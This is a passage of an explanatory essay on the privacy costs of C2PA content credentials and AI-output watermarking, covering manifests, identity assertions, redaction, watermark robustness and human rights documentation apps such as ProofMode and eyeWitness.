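# The privacy costs of certifying human-made content and of marking AI-generated content

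## Two ways to show where content came from

Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since. Work on digital provenance goes back to 2019. That year, according to Privacy Guides' *The Power of Digital Provenance in the Age of AI*, Adobe, the New York Times and Twitter announced a joint project on attributing digital content, while Microsoft and the BBC worked on a similar one. The two projects came together in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops the main open standard.

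Interest in such records has grown because people now struggle to tell AI-generated pictures, voices and video from real recordings. Two kinds of scheme address this problem. Capture certification proves that a file came from a real camera or microphone, usually through a digital signature that the device makes at or near the moment of capture. In output marking, the provider of an AI system marks what the system generates with a hidden watermark, data attached to the file, or a visible label.

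### One march, two pictures

Suppose 10,000 people march on a parliament. One of them photographs a line of police with a phone that signs its photos. That evening, someone who stayed at home types a description of the march into an image generator and gets a picture of police beating a man who does not exist. Within an hour, both pictures are on the same social network.

The phone has attached a small record to the marcher's photo, identifying it as a camera image and giving the capture time and the software used. The company that runs the image generator has attached a record to the other picture, identifying it as AI-generated, and may also have hidden a watermark in the pixels. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company adds both to its images.

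Both records can have the same format, which C2PA calls a Content Credential or, in technical writing, a manifest. A camera maker, an editing program or an AI company can each write one. The records differ in who signs them and in what the signer enters in the "digital source type" field. IPTC (2024), the press standards body that maintains the vocabulary for this field, reserves the value "digital capture" for media taken from a real-life source with a digital camera or recording device. AI providers enter a different value. Christian Paquin, a Microsoft researcher who works on the standard, compares the record to the label in a garment and notes that Microsoft's Copilot adds one to every image it generates. Google runs both schemes. By May 2026, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, the company had put its SynthID watermark into more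 than 100 billion AI-generated images and videos, and its Pixel 10 phones were signing ordinary camera photos.

### Hashes, keys, certificates and watermarks

A hash is a short number that a program computes from every bit of a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can find another file with the same hash. The marcher's phone computes the photo's hash and writes it into the manifest, next to the statements about time and software, so that those statements apply only to this photo.

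A digital signature then protects the manifest. The phone has a private key, which never leaves it, and a matching public key, which travels with the file. The phone computes the signature from the manifest and the private key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the private key produced the signature, but not to create a new signature. If a forger paints out a policeman, the hash in the manifest no longer matches the picture. If the forger also replaces the hash, the signature no longer matches the manifest.

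A viewer cannot identify the owner of a public key from the key alone. A certificate is a document in which an authority vouches for the identity of a signing key's owner. The viewer's software keeps a list of authorities it trusts and checks that one of them vouches for the certificate. These certificates use X.509, the same format that secure websites use (C2PA, 2025). The owner can be a person, a camera model, an app or a company.

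All of this is stored as metadata, meaning data kept alongside the picture in the same file. Cameras have long written the time, the model and often the location into unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. Signing makes edits detectable, but anyone can still delete the whole record, and a screenshot does not copy it.

A watermark is a set of slight changes to the pixels, sound or word choices of the content itself. A detector can read these changes, and they can survive a screenshot. A watermark can hold very little data. Some carry nothing beyond their presence, while others carry a payload, such as a number that leads to a fuller record in a database. A fingerprint serves a similar purpose without changing the content. A company computes a hash that stays the same after small edits, then stores it for later matching. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) recommends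 combining the methods, so that a viewer can recover a lost manifest through a watermark or fingerprint. A viewer could also recover a manifest that a protester had deliberately removed by taking a screenshot.

### What a viewer may conclude

| | The marcher's photo | The AI picture |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds the signal | The phone, with a key that the maker or another authority has certified | The provider of the image generator |
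| Signal present and intact | A certified device or app signed this file, and nobody has altered it since | The picture came out of this provider's system |
| Signal absent | Little: the camera may not sign, or the record may have gone missing | Little: another generator may have made it, or the mark may have worn away |

C2PA calls a Content Credential "valid" if the record is intact, even if the signer is unknown, and "trusted" if the signer is also on the coalition's list. Anyone can create a key and sign a picture with it, so a credential that is valid but not trusted is weak evidence of where the picture came from.

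Far more files lack a detectable provenance signal than have one. By mid-May 2026, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme, and many photos come from devices that never sign their files. OpenAI says a check can miss one of its own files because the file predates the marking, came from an unsupported product, had its metadata stripped by a website, or had its watermark degraded by compression or cropping. The company's checker also does not identify pictures from other firms' generators. A blank result therefore does not show whether a picture is AI-generated.

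C2PA gives mixed advice on media without credentials. In its explainer, it answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust such media, and adds that nobody should judge a file purely on whether it has credentials. In its July 2026 deployment guidance, it advises organisations to treat files with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". That is sensible for an institution sorting incoming files, but it in effect penalises protesters whose phones are too old to add credentials or who removed them for safety.

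A signal can also mislead while it is present. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Microsoft, describes "reversal attacks". An opponent of the march could load the genuine photo into an AI editor and erase a scrap of litter. The editor would truthfully record that AI had changed the picture, and a website that displays only a short "AI" label would then discredit a real photograph. A forger could also strip the marks from the AI picture, steal a signing key from a device, and sign the picture as a camera capture. The check would pass until somebody discovered the theft and removed the certificate from the trusted list. To counter misleading labels, the Microsoft team proposes showing viewers where the picture was edited, with a thumbnail of the original.

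A stolen key is harder to deal with, especially for capture certification, because an AI company signs inside its own guarded data centre while a camera signs in its owner's hands, perhaps offline. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline cameras cannot give high-confidence results, and that makers must build a protected area for keys into the hardware. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so this criticism comes from a supporter of the standard. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short paper drawn from a longer technical study, says more bluntly that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. Both criticisms are reasons to check more closely which device is signing, but any such check gives somebody more information about the device.

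### A camera recorded it, a human made it, it is true

The marcher's signature supports the claim that a camera sensor recorded the picture. People easily mistake this for a claim that a human made the picture, or that what it shows is true. Even in ordinary cases, one of these claims can be true when another is false.

Even the claim "a sensor recorded this" needs some care. Phones routinely merge several exposures into one image, and IPTC has a separate category for these multi-frame captures. A camera that signs its photos will also produce a valid signature when pointed at a screen showing an AI-generated image, because its sensor did record the light from the screen.

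A camera's signature does not show whether a human made something. A security camera can sign footage with nobody present, and a digital painting can be entirely human work even though no sensor was involved. The core C2PA standard does not cover personal identity, but a separate extension lets people and organisations attach their names. The lack of an AI label does not prove human work either, because an unmarked picture may come from a generator that adds no marks.

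Neither method shows whether an image gives a true account of events. The photo of the police line could be genuine but a year old, with a new caption, or the photographer could have cropped out whatever the police were facing. Young and colleagues write that valid provenance shows viewers who signed, and viewers must then decide how far to believe that signer. Privacy Guides gives the example of a credential that shows an image came from the BBC but not whether to trust the BBC. Likewise, a mark detected in the AI picture does not establish that the event never happened, because people also use generators to illustrate real events.

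### How a file with no name in it can point to a person

A signature may compromise privacy even if it doesn't contain a name. Two ideas from internet engineering explain why. The first is the anonymity set, which *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) defines as a group of individuals whom a particular observer cannot tell apart. Here it is the group of people who could have taken the photo, given the available evidence.

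Suppose the manifest names the phone model and the editing app, and nothing about the owner. The march had 10,000 people. If 2% of them carry that model, 200 remain. If 5% of those 200 use that app, 10 remain:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10

The details can identify someone even though nobody recorded a name. The phone divides the crowd by 50 and the app divides it by 20, which leaves ten people. A further detail shared by only one in ten of them would leave a single person. This calculation requires that 5% of that phone's owners have the app. An analyst who knows only the app's overall popularity has to assume that phone and app are unrelated. If the app sells mostly to owners of expensive phones, more than ten people would remain.

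The set of possible photographers also depends on who is looking. A newspaper reader learns that the photographer owned a certain phone but doesn't know which marchers own one, so the set is still close to the whole march. A police force with a list of the phones present and the app company's customer records could list ten names. An observer who keeps old records can continue narrowing the list as new records arrive.

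Linkability means that an observer or issuer can tell that two files came from the same signer or device. Suppose the marcher's phone signs every photo with the same key, and she once posted a picture of her cat under her own name. Anyone who compares the certificates on the two photos can see that they match, which narrows the ten suspects to her. Even without the cat picture, signed photos from a second march could identify her if she were the only one of the ten who attended both. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe this risk as a reason for Google not to reuse keys.

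It also matters who can link the files. Using a fresh certificate for each photo stops viewers from linking the photos, but it does not by itself stop the authority that issued the certificates. Paquin (2026) points out in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that the authority can always recognise certificates it issued.

The AI picture also has an anonymity set. If its watermark shows only which generator produced it, the set is every user of that generator. If the watermark instead carries a number unique to the image, the provider may be able to look up the account that generated it. OpenAI states that its public checker does not identify who created a file, but that does not rule out a provider keeping this information in its own logs.

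### Who pays in privacy

Capture certification works only if honest makers disclose something, even if it is just that a certain kind of device was at a certain place. Output marking puts the duty to disclose on AI providers. This suggests the hypothesis that certification places a privacy burden on people who record real events, including those in most danger, while the burden of marking falls on AI companies and perhaps their users.

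There is some support for the claim about certification. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, by the human rights video organisation WITNESS, draws on the experience of journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes WITNESS calling these groups the most exposed. Paquin describes a news agency that wants to show that one of its photographers took a picture without being able to tell which one, so that no government can force it to reveal the name. Ordinary certificates cannot do that. Signing is voluntary, but Paquin expects that platforms may come to favour signed files, much as trust on the web shifted to secure sites. A marcher who wants people to believe her would then have less choice about signing.

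The part of the hypothesis about marking is less certain. A law aimed at AI output can also cover cameras and the websites that host pictures, so a watermark rule might affect a journalist who never used AI. WITNESS adds that checking a file can leave a record of who checked it, which exposes viewers too. The hypothesis would be false if a camera maker could sign photos so that neither viewers nor the issuer could link them, or if a government required AI providers to tie each marked picture to a verified user.

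## Content Credentials and what they record about people

How much a signed photo reveals about the marcher depends on what her phone puts into the manifest. The C2PA standard sets the manifest's structure and requires a few entries, but leaves most of the rest to the company that builds the camera or app. According to C2PA, the current version in July 2026 was 2.4, which covered images, audio, PDFs, office documents and live video. Version 2.3 had added plain text in December 2025, and software can hide a manifest in text as a run of invisible characters.

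### From a single statement to a trusted record

When the marcher takes a photo, her phone writes a set of assertions, which are labelled statements about the photo. One might give the make of the camera, and another might hold a thumbnail. A separate assertion, which C2PA calls a hard binding, holds the picture's hash. Each manifest may have only one hard binding.

Next the phone builds a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it. The signature protects the list from undetected changes, the hashes protect the assertions, and the hard binding protects the picture. Because the signature covers only an assertion's hash, somebody can later delete the assertion without breaking the signature.

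The claim also separates assertions that the signer "created" from those it "gathered" elsewhere, such as a caption that a user typed. The signer vouches only for the created ones. If the GPS position is in the photo's ordinary metadata and the hash covers it, nobody can alter it unnoticed, but the signer does not vouch for it. If the phone copies the position into a created assertion, the signer is asserting that the photo was taken there, which gives an investigator a signed statement of where the phone was.

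The assertions, the claim and the signature together form the manifest. Suppose the marcher sends her photo to a newspaper and the picture editor crops it. The editor's software adds a second manifest, which names the phone's photo as an "ingredient", and keeps the phone's manifest inside the file. A reader of the published picture can trace it through the newspaper's manifest to the phone's. Each manifest has its own random identifier, so an observer can recognise the phone's manifest in both the newspaper's crop and a copy that the marcher posted under her own name.

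C2PA's trust list names the authorities that issue certificates to cameras, apps and online services. Since June 2025 the conformance programme has assessed those authorities, along with products that write or read credentials. By May 2026 more than 120 further companies had expressed interest in the programme, and there was a queue. A company outside the programme can still build to the standard and declare itself compliant.

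C2PA keeps another list for time-stamping authorities, outside services that sign the time. In its implementation guidance, C2PA strongly recommends that a device obtain a time-stamp when it signs, or soon afterwards if it is offline. Viewers can then accept the signature even after the certificate has expired. The time-stamp also gives investigators independent evidence that the photo existed by a certain minute.

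### The same record for a camera and an AI generator

Every standard manifest must record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. If the new file has content, the manifest must also record the digital source type. A phone enters "digital capture", while an image generator enters "trained algorithmic media". A third value covers photos in which an editor has used AI to fill in part of the scene.

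Both schemes use the same format, so an AI company can record personal details as easily as a camera maker can. C2PA allows the user's prompt, and any picture the user supplied, to be stored as ingredients of the AI output. The person who invented the police beating might publish the exact words of the request along with the result. C2PA's (2024) list of possible harms includes AI tools that make people sign in and then write personal information into the credential. Marking AI output can therefore burden users as well as AI companies.

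### Compulsory entries, optional entries and defaults

| What a manifest can show | Where it sits | Status in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| The app, service or device product that signed | Signing certificate | Compulsory |
| Whether the file is new, and whether it came from a camera or AI | Actions assertion | Compulsory |
| An identifier for this manifest | Manifest label | Compulsory |
| Camera details and GPS position | Metadata assertion | Optional |
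| Time | Time-stamp or actions assertion | Optional; C2PA strongly recommends a time-stamp |
| Crops, colour changes and other edits | Actions assertion | Optional, but nobody may redact them later |
| An earlier version of the picture | Ingredient, with or without a thumbnail | Usual when software opens an existing file |
| Prompt | Ingredient | Optional |
| Account, employer or legal name | Identity assertion | Optional |

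The compulsory entries include neither a name nor a place, but the optional ones are not unusual. C2PA's own worked example of a camera photo includes the GPS position, and since version 2.0 the claim has had a dedicated field for the operating system. If the phone model and editing app have already narrowed the people at the march to ten, the operating system could narrow them further.

A less obvious risk is that thumbnails can reveal what an edit removed. If the marcher blurs a friend's face in an editing app, the app may store a small picture of the unblurred original as the ingredient's thumbnail. C2PA also warns developers that a thumbnail file can hold its own metadata, including personal information.

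The manufacturer often chooses what to include. C2PA "strongly encourages" manufacturers to let people control some of the data, and recommends that people opt in and see a preview before the software signs. The specification requires neither. A product that signs by default, as Copilot does, doesn't have to record everything by default. For example, a phone can sign every photo and leave out its location.

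### Names, accounts and identity documents

Early versions of the standard had fields for people, but C2PA removed them in version 2.0, in January 2024, and reserved its new trust list for hardware and software. According to Quinn's (2025) slides for IPTC, the metadata assertions that could identify people or organisations moved to a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* now refers anyone who wants to name a person or organisation to CAWG's specifications. The phone's signature certifies only what the phone did, but the same manifest can include a second signed statement, the identity assertion, that identifies the photographer.

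To make an identity assertion, the credential holder signs at least the hard binding, so that the name applies only to this picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions*, documentation for a set of open-source tools, describes two ways to sign. A news organisation or other large body can use its own X.509 certificate. An individual can use an "identity claims aggregator", an intermediary that the Creator Assertions Working Group added in a draft of version 1.1 of its *Identity Assertion* (2024).

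An aggregator gathers evidence about a person from social media sites and companies that verify identity documents. It checks that evidence and issues a credential for a single file. The Content Authenticity Initiative lists verified websites, social media accounts, official identity documents, and professional accreditations and affiliations as evidence a creator might use. The aggregator could learn from this evidence which accounts and documents belong to the same person. Since it issues a credential for each file, it could also keep a list of the files that person signed, even if readers saw only a pseudonym.

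The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* notes that anyone can create an issuer and use it to assert any identity. The initiative's software therefore treats an aggregator as untrusted unless an operator has put it on an approved list. This is a sound defence against impersonation, but a group of dissidents who ran their own aggregator would need outsiders to approve it.

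These links worry the World Privacy Forum, a data-privacy nonprofit that published *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025). According to Fortune's *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (2025), the group argues that people widely mistake C2PA for a deepfake detector. The group sees C2PA as a new layer of media infrastructure that generates "vast amounts of shareable data about creators" and can connect to commercial, government and even biometric identity systems. The aggregator design confirms at least the commercial and government connections, since it accepts official documents and relies on verification companies, but nobody has to use it to produce a valid credential. Kaye and Dixon did not review the conformance programme, so their findings concern what the framework permits more than what certified products do.

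### What redaction can remove

Suppose the newspaper wants to publish the marcher's photo without its GPS position. Under the rules in version 2.3, the newspaper's software treats the photo as an ingredient and either deletes the metadata assertion from the phone's manifest or overwrites the assertion's contents with zeros. It then records the deletion in a new claim, which the newspaper signs. The phone's signature still passes the check because the phone's claim has not changed.

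The new claim must identify the deleted assertion by its label, so a reader can see that the newspaper removed, say, metadata or a thumbnail. C2PA intends this, because it helps people judge whether a removal was acceptable. But the police can also see what kind of information was removed and ask the newspaper about it.

C2PA forbids redacting the actions assertion or the hard binding, so a list of edits cannot be removed once someone has included it. Redaction also works only on assertions, so it cannot remove the phone's certificate.

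The phone's claim still contains the hash of the deleted assertion. An investigator who knew everything in that assertion except the position could hash a version for each of a million candidate positions and check for a match within seconds. The format lets software mix 16 or 32 random bytes into an assertion before hashing it. With 16 bytes, there are 2¹²⁸ possibilities for each candidate position, so guessing is infeasible if the software deletes the random bytes along with the assertion.

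A newspaper can protect a source more thoroughly by replacing all of a file's manifests with one of its own. C2PA generally advises against this because it discards the file's history, but accepts that a publisher may want to remove all capture and editing details and leave only its own publishing information. Readers must then trust the newspaper, as they did before credentials existed. A maker could also encrypt the camera details so that only someone with the key can read them. Neither step affects fuller copies already in circulation.

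### How a stripped file can lead back to its manifest

Deleting metadata is an old and simple way to protect privacy. According to C2PA's guidance, many publishers, including the New York Times, remove it from their images, and social networks often do the same when they compress an upload. A watermark or fingerprint, which C2PA calls a "soft binding", can still lead a viewer back to the lost record.

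For this to work, someone must first have stored a copy of the manifest in an online repository. The viewer's software sends the watermark's identifier or the fingerprint to the repository, which returns any matching manifests. C2PA has published a common interface for these searches, so one program can query repositories run by different companies.

Someone other than the photographer may store the manifest. In one of C2PA's illustrations, a photojournalist, Alice, licenses a signed picture to a publisher. The publisher computes the soft binding, and a copy of the full record, including the part from Alice's camera, goes into a repository run by a group of news providers. A member of the public later finds the picture on social media with its credentials missing and uses the repository to recover them. This helps readers check the news, but if Alice had since decided that the record endangered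 her, she would need the repository's help to withdraw it.

C2PA recommends that soft bindings be opt-in, and that repositories let creators delete records or close them to public searches. It does not require anyone to store manifests remotely, and no central repository holds them all. These limits make mass searches harder, but the operator of a repository closed to the public may still have to comply with a court order. C2PA also acknowledges in its guidance that a search may turn up an earlier manifest containing details that someone has since redacted, such as a marcher's GPS position.

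Searching also reduces the viewer's privacy. Some queries upload the whole picture to the service, while others send only the watermark's identifier or the fingerprint. C2PA recommends asking viewers before searching and, where practical, doing the computation on their devices.

### How often soft bindings survive

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) measured how well such recovery works. The study tested 12 watermarking methods in 39 configurations, on 85 images, 46 audio clips and six video clips. It tested 35 fingerprinting methods, with registries of up to 98,985 images. It used openly available models, so the results do not cover every commercial product. C2PA's list of soft-binding algorithms had 53 entries in September 2026.

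Ordinary compression did little damage to the better image watermarks. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the top-ranked configuration, PixelSeal at a low strength, kept 98.8% of its bits. The methods differed more after cropping. When the researchers cropped each image to the central quarter of its area, half the width and half the height, PixelSeal kept 82.6% of its bits and WAM kept 96.4%. Video Seal and every version of TrustMark fell to about 50%, no better than random guessing.

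PixelSeal's 256-bit message survived JPEG compression without error in only 31.8% of images, but every image passed a looser test of whether enough bits matched the message the researchers expected. An investigator who already suspects that a picture belongs to a particular manifest can use the looser test. Someone who needs an exact lookup of an unknown identifier needs every bit, or a watermark with built-in error correction. TrustMark has such correction, and at its default strength it gave the exact identifier for every image after the same compression.

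The researchers tested fingerprints against harsher changes, including rotations, captions and simulated screenshots. They set the threshold so that two unrelated pictures would match about once in ten million comparisons. At that setting, the best method found up to 75.5% of the altered images, and the best one licensed for commercial use found 65.0%. In a separate test on watermarked pictures, the watermark, the fingerprint or both worked on 69% of the altered copies.

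Those are poor odds for someone who alters a picture to separate it from its stored manifest. The 69% is an average over the changes the researchers chose, so it does not give the risk for any one screenshot. The watermark tests also did not include deliberate attacks. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite earlier work proving that adding noise to an image and then reconstructing it can remove invisible watermarks. A skilled person may therefore be able to separate a picture from its manifest when an ordinary phone owner would not.

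Errors can also point to the wrong person. The expected number of false matches is the size of the registry multiplied by the chance of a false match in each comparison. For a registry of ten million pictures, at the rate used in the benchmark, that gives

10,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 1

On average, then, each search for an unregistered picture would return one wrong record that passes the threshold. If that record contained a name, the search could credit the picture to someone who didn't take it. C2PA recommends that a person compare the pictures before accepting a match. Fingerprints can also leak a picture's content. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from several common types of fingerprint, and C2PA's format writes the fingerprint into the manifest.

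### C2PA's own assessment of the harms

C2PA has examined many of these dangers itself. C2PA (2024) rated possible harms by severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate effect on vulnerable groups. The ratings most relevant to privacy include these:

| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Effect on vulnerable groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer options for anonymity and pseudonymity | High | High | High |
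| Records that people cannot delete | Moderate | High | High |
| Policing that combines credentials with other data | High | Moderate | High |
| Use of stored manifests to enforce restrictive speech laws | High | Low to moderate | High |
| Workplaces that require credentialed tools | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Pressure to take part in order to sell work or reach an audience | Moderate | Moderate | High |
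| Real media that look false because they lack credentials | High | High | High |

The ratings show that the organisation behind the standard regards a loss of anonymity as likely. They are judgements, and most of the supporting examples come from other technologies, such as the exposure of people who used the dating app Grindr. They do not measure how often credentials have harmed anyone.

C2PA replies to each of the surveillance harms in much the same way, saying that its specifications are "open, global and opt in", that they never require sensitive information, and that since version 2.0 the assertions that C2PA controls cannot contain explicit personal identifiers. The reply follows a founding principle, reproduced in WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, that the specifications must not require the identity of anyone who makes a statement about a file.

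The reply is largely right about identity. The marcher can produce a valid manifest with no name, account or location, and Paquin describes further ways to hide the signer. But the rule against personal identifiers covers only C2PA's own assertions. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* describes an extension point that lets a manifest hold arbitrary metadata and credentials. A product can use this extension point to add a name and still follow the standard.

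### Who does the opting in

The claim that signing is opt-in is weaker, because the person who chooses to sign is often not the person whose information is exposed. In its July 2026 deployment guidance, C2PA tells organisations to ask vendors whether their tools apply credentials automatically, "without relying on individuals to enable a setting". This makes sense for a government agency that wants to label all its AI images, but the guidance also covers official photographs. It is hard to reconcile with C2PA's earlier advice that each creator should opt in after seeing a preview, since an agency that follows the newer advice makes that choice for its photographers.

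Employers can also make signing a condition of the job. C2PA foresaw this and rated the harm as low to moderate, but its rating concerns workers who have to disclose their creative techniques, and a news photographer in a hostile country faces greater risks. SMPTE's *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025), a research talk to film and television engineers, warned that field journalists may face physical danger if newsroom systems reveal their identities, locations or equipment. C2PA again recommends opt-in tools in response to workplace requirements, but this recommendation does not bind an editor who accepts only signed pictures.

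A distributor can create similar pressure without a formal rule. Kaye and Dixon observe that people may trust a file less merely because it lacks C2PA metadata, and C2PA gave that harm its highest rating on all five scales. It also considered that credentialed journalism might sell for a higher price. In 2024 C2PA did not expect large social networks to require credentials, but Paquin foresees a preference for signed files, which would put much the same pressure on the marcher.

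Such pressures may matter more when they come from a hostile state, and WITNESS has worked through seven adversarial scenarios involving identity disclosure, profiling and surveillance. C2PA's list of remedies includes lobbying against abusive laws and setting up separate compliance mechanisms for products that ignore its principles. The conformance programme opened a year after that list appeared and could have served as such a mechanism, but C2PA's description of it for buyers covers correctness, security and interoperability, and does not mention a privacy test.

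## Human rights footage: what signing proves and whom it can expose

People who film abuses have good reason to want signed footage, because those they accuse often call the evidence fake. WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) describes such denials as a dominant threat in the conflicts the organisation documents. Both the problem and the apps that human rights groups built to deal with it are older than today's image generators.

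### From Syrian videos to ProofMode

In April 2017, Russia and the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, were dismissing videos of chemical attacks as staged. WITNESS's *Why Proof?* (2017) explains how much work it took to answer them. To establish where a video was filmed, the Syrian Archive, a group that verifies footage of the war, compared buildings, mountains, trees and minarets with satellite images and analysed regional accents. A reliable record of the time and place, made during filming, would have spared the group some of this work.

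WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which develops secure phone software for activists, had by then spent several years on such records. They released an app called InformaCam in late 2013, according to WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn’t Happen*. WITNESS had already warned, in a February 2013 post listed on its *Secure SmartCam* page, that repressive regimes identify activists with the same information that journalists and judges need for verification.

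A related app, CameraV, proved complicated, and people had to remember to open it in a crisis. The Guardian Project therefore designed ProofMode, released in February 2017, to run unnoticed in the background. One of its developers, n8fr8 (2017), describes the process in *Combating “Fake News” With a Smartphone “Proof Mode”*. The app creates a signing key when it is installed. Whenever the user takes a photo, ProofMode computes the file's hash and collects readings from the phone, such as its position, altitude and nearby networks. It puts the readings in a table, signs both the photo and the table, and stores this proof in separate files, leaving the photo unchanged.

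Keeping the proof separate gives the photographer more control over who sees it. C2PA software usually puts the manifest inside the picture, where every viewer can read it. A ProofMode user can post the picture alone and send the proof only to a lawyer or journalist. She still has to remove any location data the phone's camera saved in the picture.

She can also send just a short string of characters from the proof, which fits in a text message. If the marcher texts this string to a lawyer on the night of the march, she can hide the photo until she has left the country. When she hands the photo over, the lawyer can check it against the string and show that the photo existed that night. Her phone company would still have a record of the message.

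The signature does not show that the readings were correct, because a modified phone could report a false position. In 2017 the Guardian Project was adding SafetyNet, a Google service, to make this harder. Google's servers signed a statement about whether anyone had modified the phone, together with the file's hash and the time. This made the proof stronger, but the photographer's phone also had to contact Google about the file.

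ProofMode does not ask for a name or an account. It calls its approach pseudonymous, which is weaker than anonymous, because each installation signs everything with the same key. In 2017 the table also held the phone's make and model, its IP address and a unique device number. Anyone who received the full proof for two photos could tell that both photos came from the same phone. If the police later seized that phone, the device number could tie its owner to both. WITNESS presented the same feature as a benefit, because an investigator can compare the key and the device number to establish which phone took a picture.

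### eyeWitness and a trial in the Congo

The eyeWitness to Atrocities app, a project of the International Bar Association, was built for criminal courts, which want to know who has handled a piece of evidence since its creation. According to TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities*, the app sends recordings securely to protected storage so that lawyers can later trace them from the phone to the courtroom.

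eyeWitness has told users since the app's launch in 2015 that they can remain anonymous. A documenter who does so is still trusting one organisation with recordings that show where she was and when. This is a different bargain from ProofMode's, in which the photographer keeps the proof and chooses each recipient. A court gets a better account of the evidence, but a break-in at the storage could expose many documenters at once.

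The app's first test in court came in 2018 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A mobile military court in Kalehe, South Kivu, tried two commanders of the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda, a rebel militia. *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes* recounts that the commanders' men had attacked villagers they believed supported a rival group. Lawyers for the victims presented photos and videos taken with the app, which had embedded the time and location. On 21 September the court convicted both commanders of murder and torture as crimes against humanity, and of pillage and arson. WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* reports that both received life sentences.

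People who worked on the case disagree about how much the footage mattered. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Pro Bono Project Leads to Crimes Against Humanity Ruling in the DRC* (2018) calls it "central to the convictions", but the law firm had helped with the app since its inception. Lawyers who advised on the case are more cautious, writing in Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes* that photos and videos can be a crucial part of a case but will never be enough alone. For crimes against humanity, prosecutors must prove a widespread or systematic attack on civilians as well as the individual killings, and a signature on a video of one village cannot prove such an attack.

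The more modest account is more convincing because it explains what the footage contributed. Daniele Perissi of TRIAL International, which supported the victims, points out in *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time* that such pictures may be the judges' only view of a distant crime scene. The app gave the court grounds to accept that the pictures came from that place, but lawyers and witnesses still had to connect the pictures to the accused.

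Later figures also suggest that signing saves only part of the work. humanrightsdefenders.blog reports that people have made more than 85,000 recordings with the app, and that reviewers have spent more than 55,000 hours on visual evidence. If all of those hours went on the app's own recordings, that is about 39 minutes for each one:

55,000 × 60 ÷ 85,000 ≈ 39

This work produced 104 legal dossiers for bodies such as the United Nations and the International Criminal Court. According to the International Bar Association's *Technology meets justice*, the footage has also supported compensation claims in Ukraine.

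A Content Credential would not necessarily do as well in court. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the C2PA specifications make only two security claims, which are that checking software can detect tampering with the credential and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The format lets the hash skip certain parts, and someone could alter those without breaking the signature. The paper calls for a system that detects a change to any part of the file, including the ordinary metadata. In a war crimes case, detecting such changes could decide whether the court accepts a camera's record of the location.

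### Seven invented cases

WITNESS helped bring the idea behind ProofMode into C2PA. In its article on the first version of the C2PA standard, WITNESS imagined a human rights defender filming a war crime with a C2PA camera, then blurring people's faces in C2PA editing software. Viewers could see which parts she had changed. WITNESS wanted this to work in everyday devices because niche apps reach few people.

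The same article contains early warnings about the first version of the standard, which allowed anonymous and pseudonymous signing but still let products require a personal identifier. Certificates were expensive, and people who signed with a key that no authority had certified would look less credible. WITNESS co-chaired the C2PA task force that studied these harms. Jacobo Castellanos, who co-chairs the task force according to Tech Policy Press' *Jacobo Castellanos*, was the lead author of WITNESS's July 2026 report on C2PA and surveillance.

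Castellanos presented the report in Geneva on 8 July. It describes three ways harm could occur: governments may misuse regulation, powerful actors may take control of the system's architecture, and companies may make mistakes in their products. Seven adversarial scenarios show how these could affect particular people. About thirty experts reviewed the work. WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* mentions a companion paper with the technical analysis.

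The scenarios are constructed, although WITNESS calls the report "grounded in reality". Techdirt describes them as fictional, and *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (Phillips, 2026), by a lawyer who attended the launch, calls them "possible stories". They can show whether a harm is possible under the present rules, but not how often it happens. A reader can test whether a harm is possible by checking that the standard allows each step and that a product or law would plausibly bring it about.

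### The filmmaker whose software adds her name

In one scenario, a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA editing software because her international distributors require it. During installation, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, using CAWG's identity assertion. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel, but she has never opened it.

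Late in production, she happens to film a confrontation between workers organising without official recognition and their managers. She decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but she exports it as usual, and the file contains her name.

Every step is possible under the standard. The opt-in and preview that C2PA recommends would probably have warned her, but the software company does not have to offer them. The distributors' demand is also plausible, since they want credentials for the finished film and have no reason to think about a clip she sends elsewhere.

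The organisation abroad could hide her name from the public by removing the manifest before publishing the clip, but her name would already be on the organisation's computers and in any copy that someone intercepted on the way. An identity assertion is also harder to disown than a name typed into ordinary metadata, because a signature ties it to that clip. The workers in the clip may also be in danger if the managers learn who was filming and question her about them.

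This is probably the easiest of the three cases to prevent, because leaving names out by default would not weaken the credential's evidence about how she edited the film.

### The organisation that its tool gives away

In a second scenario, a human rights organisation documents war crimes. It takes careful precautions and leaves its name out of footage from the conflict zone. In safer regions, it signs footage with its own name, which tribunals and monitoring bodies value. It uses the same signing tool in both places.

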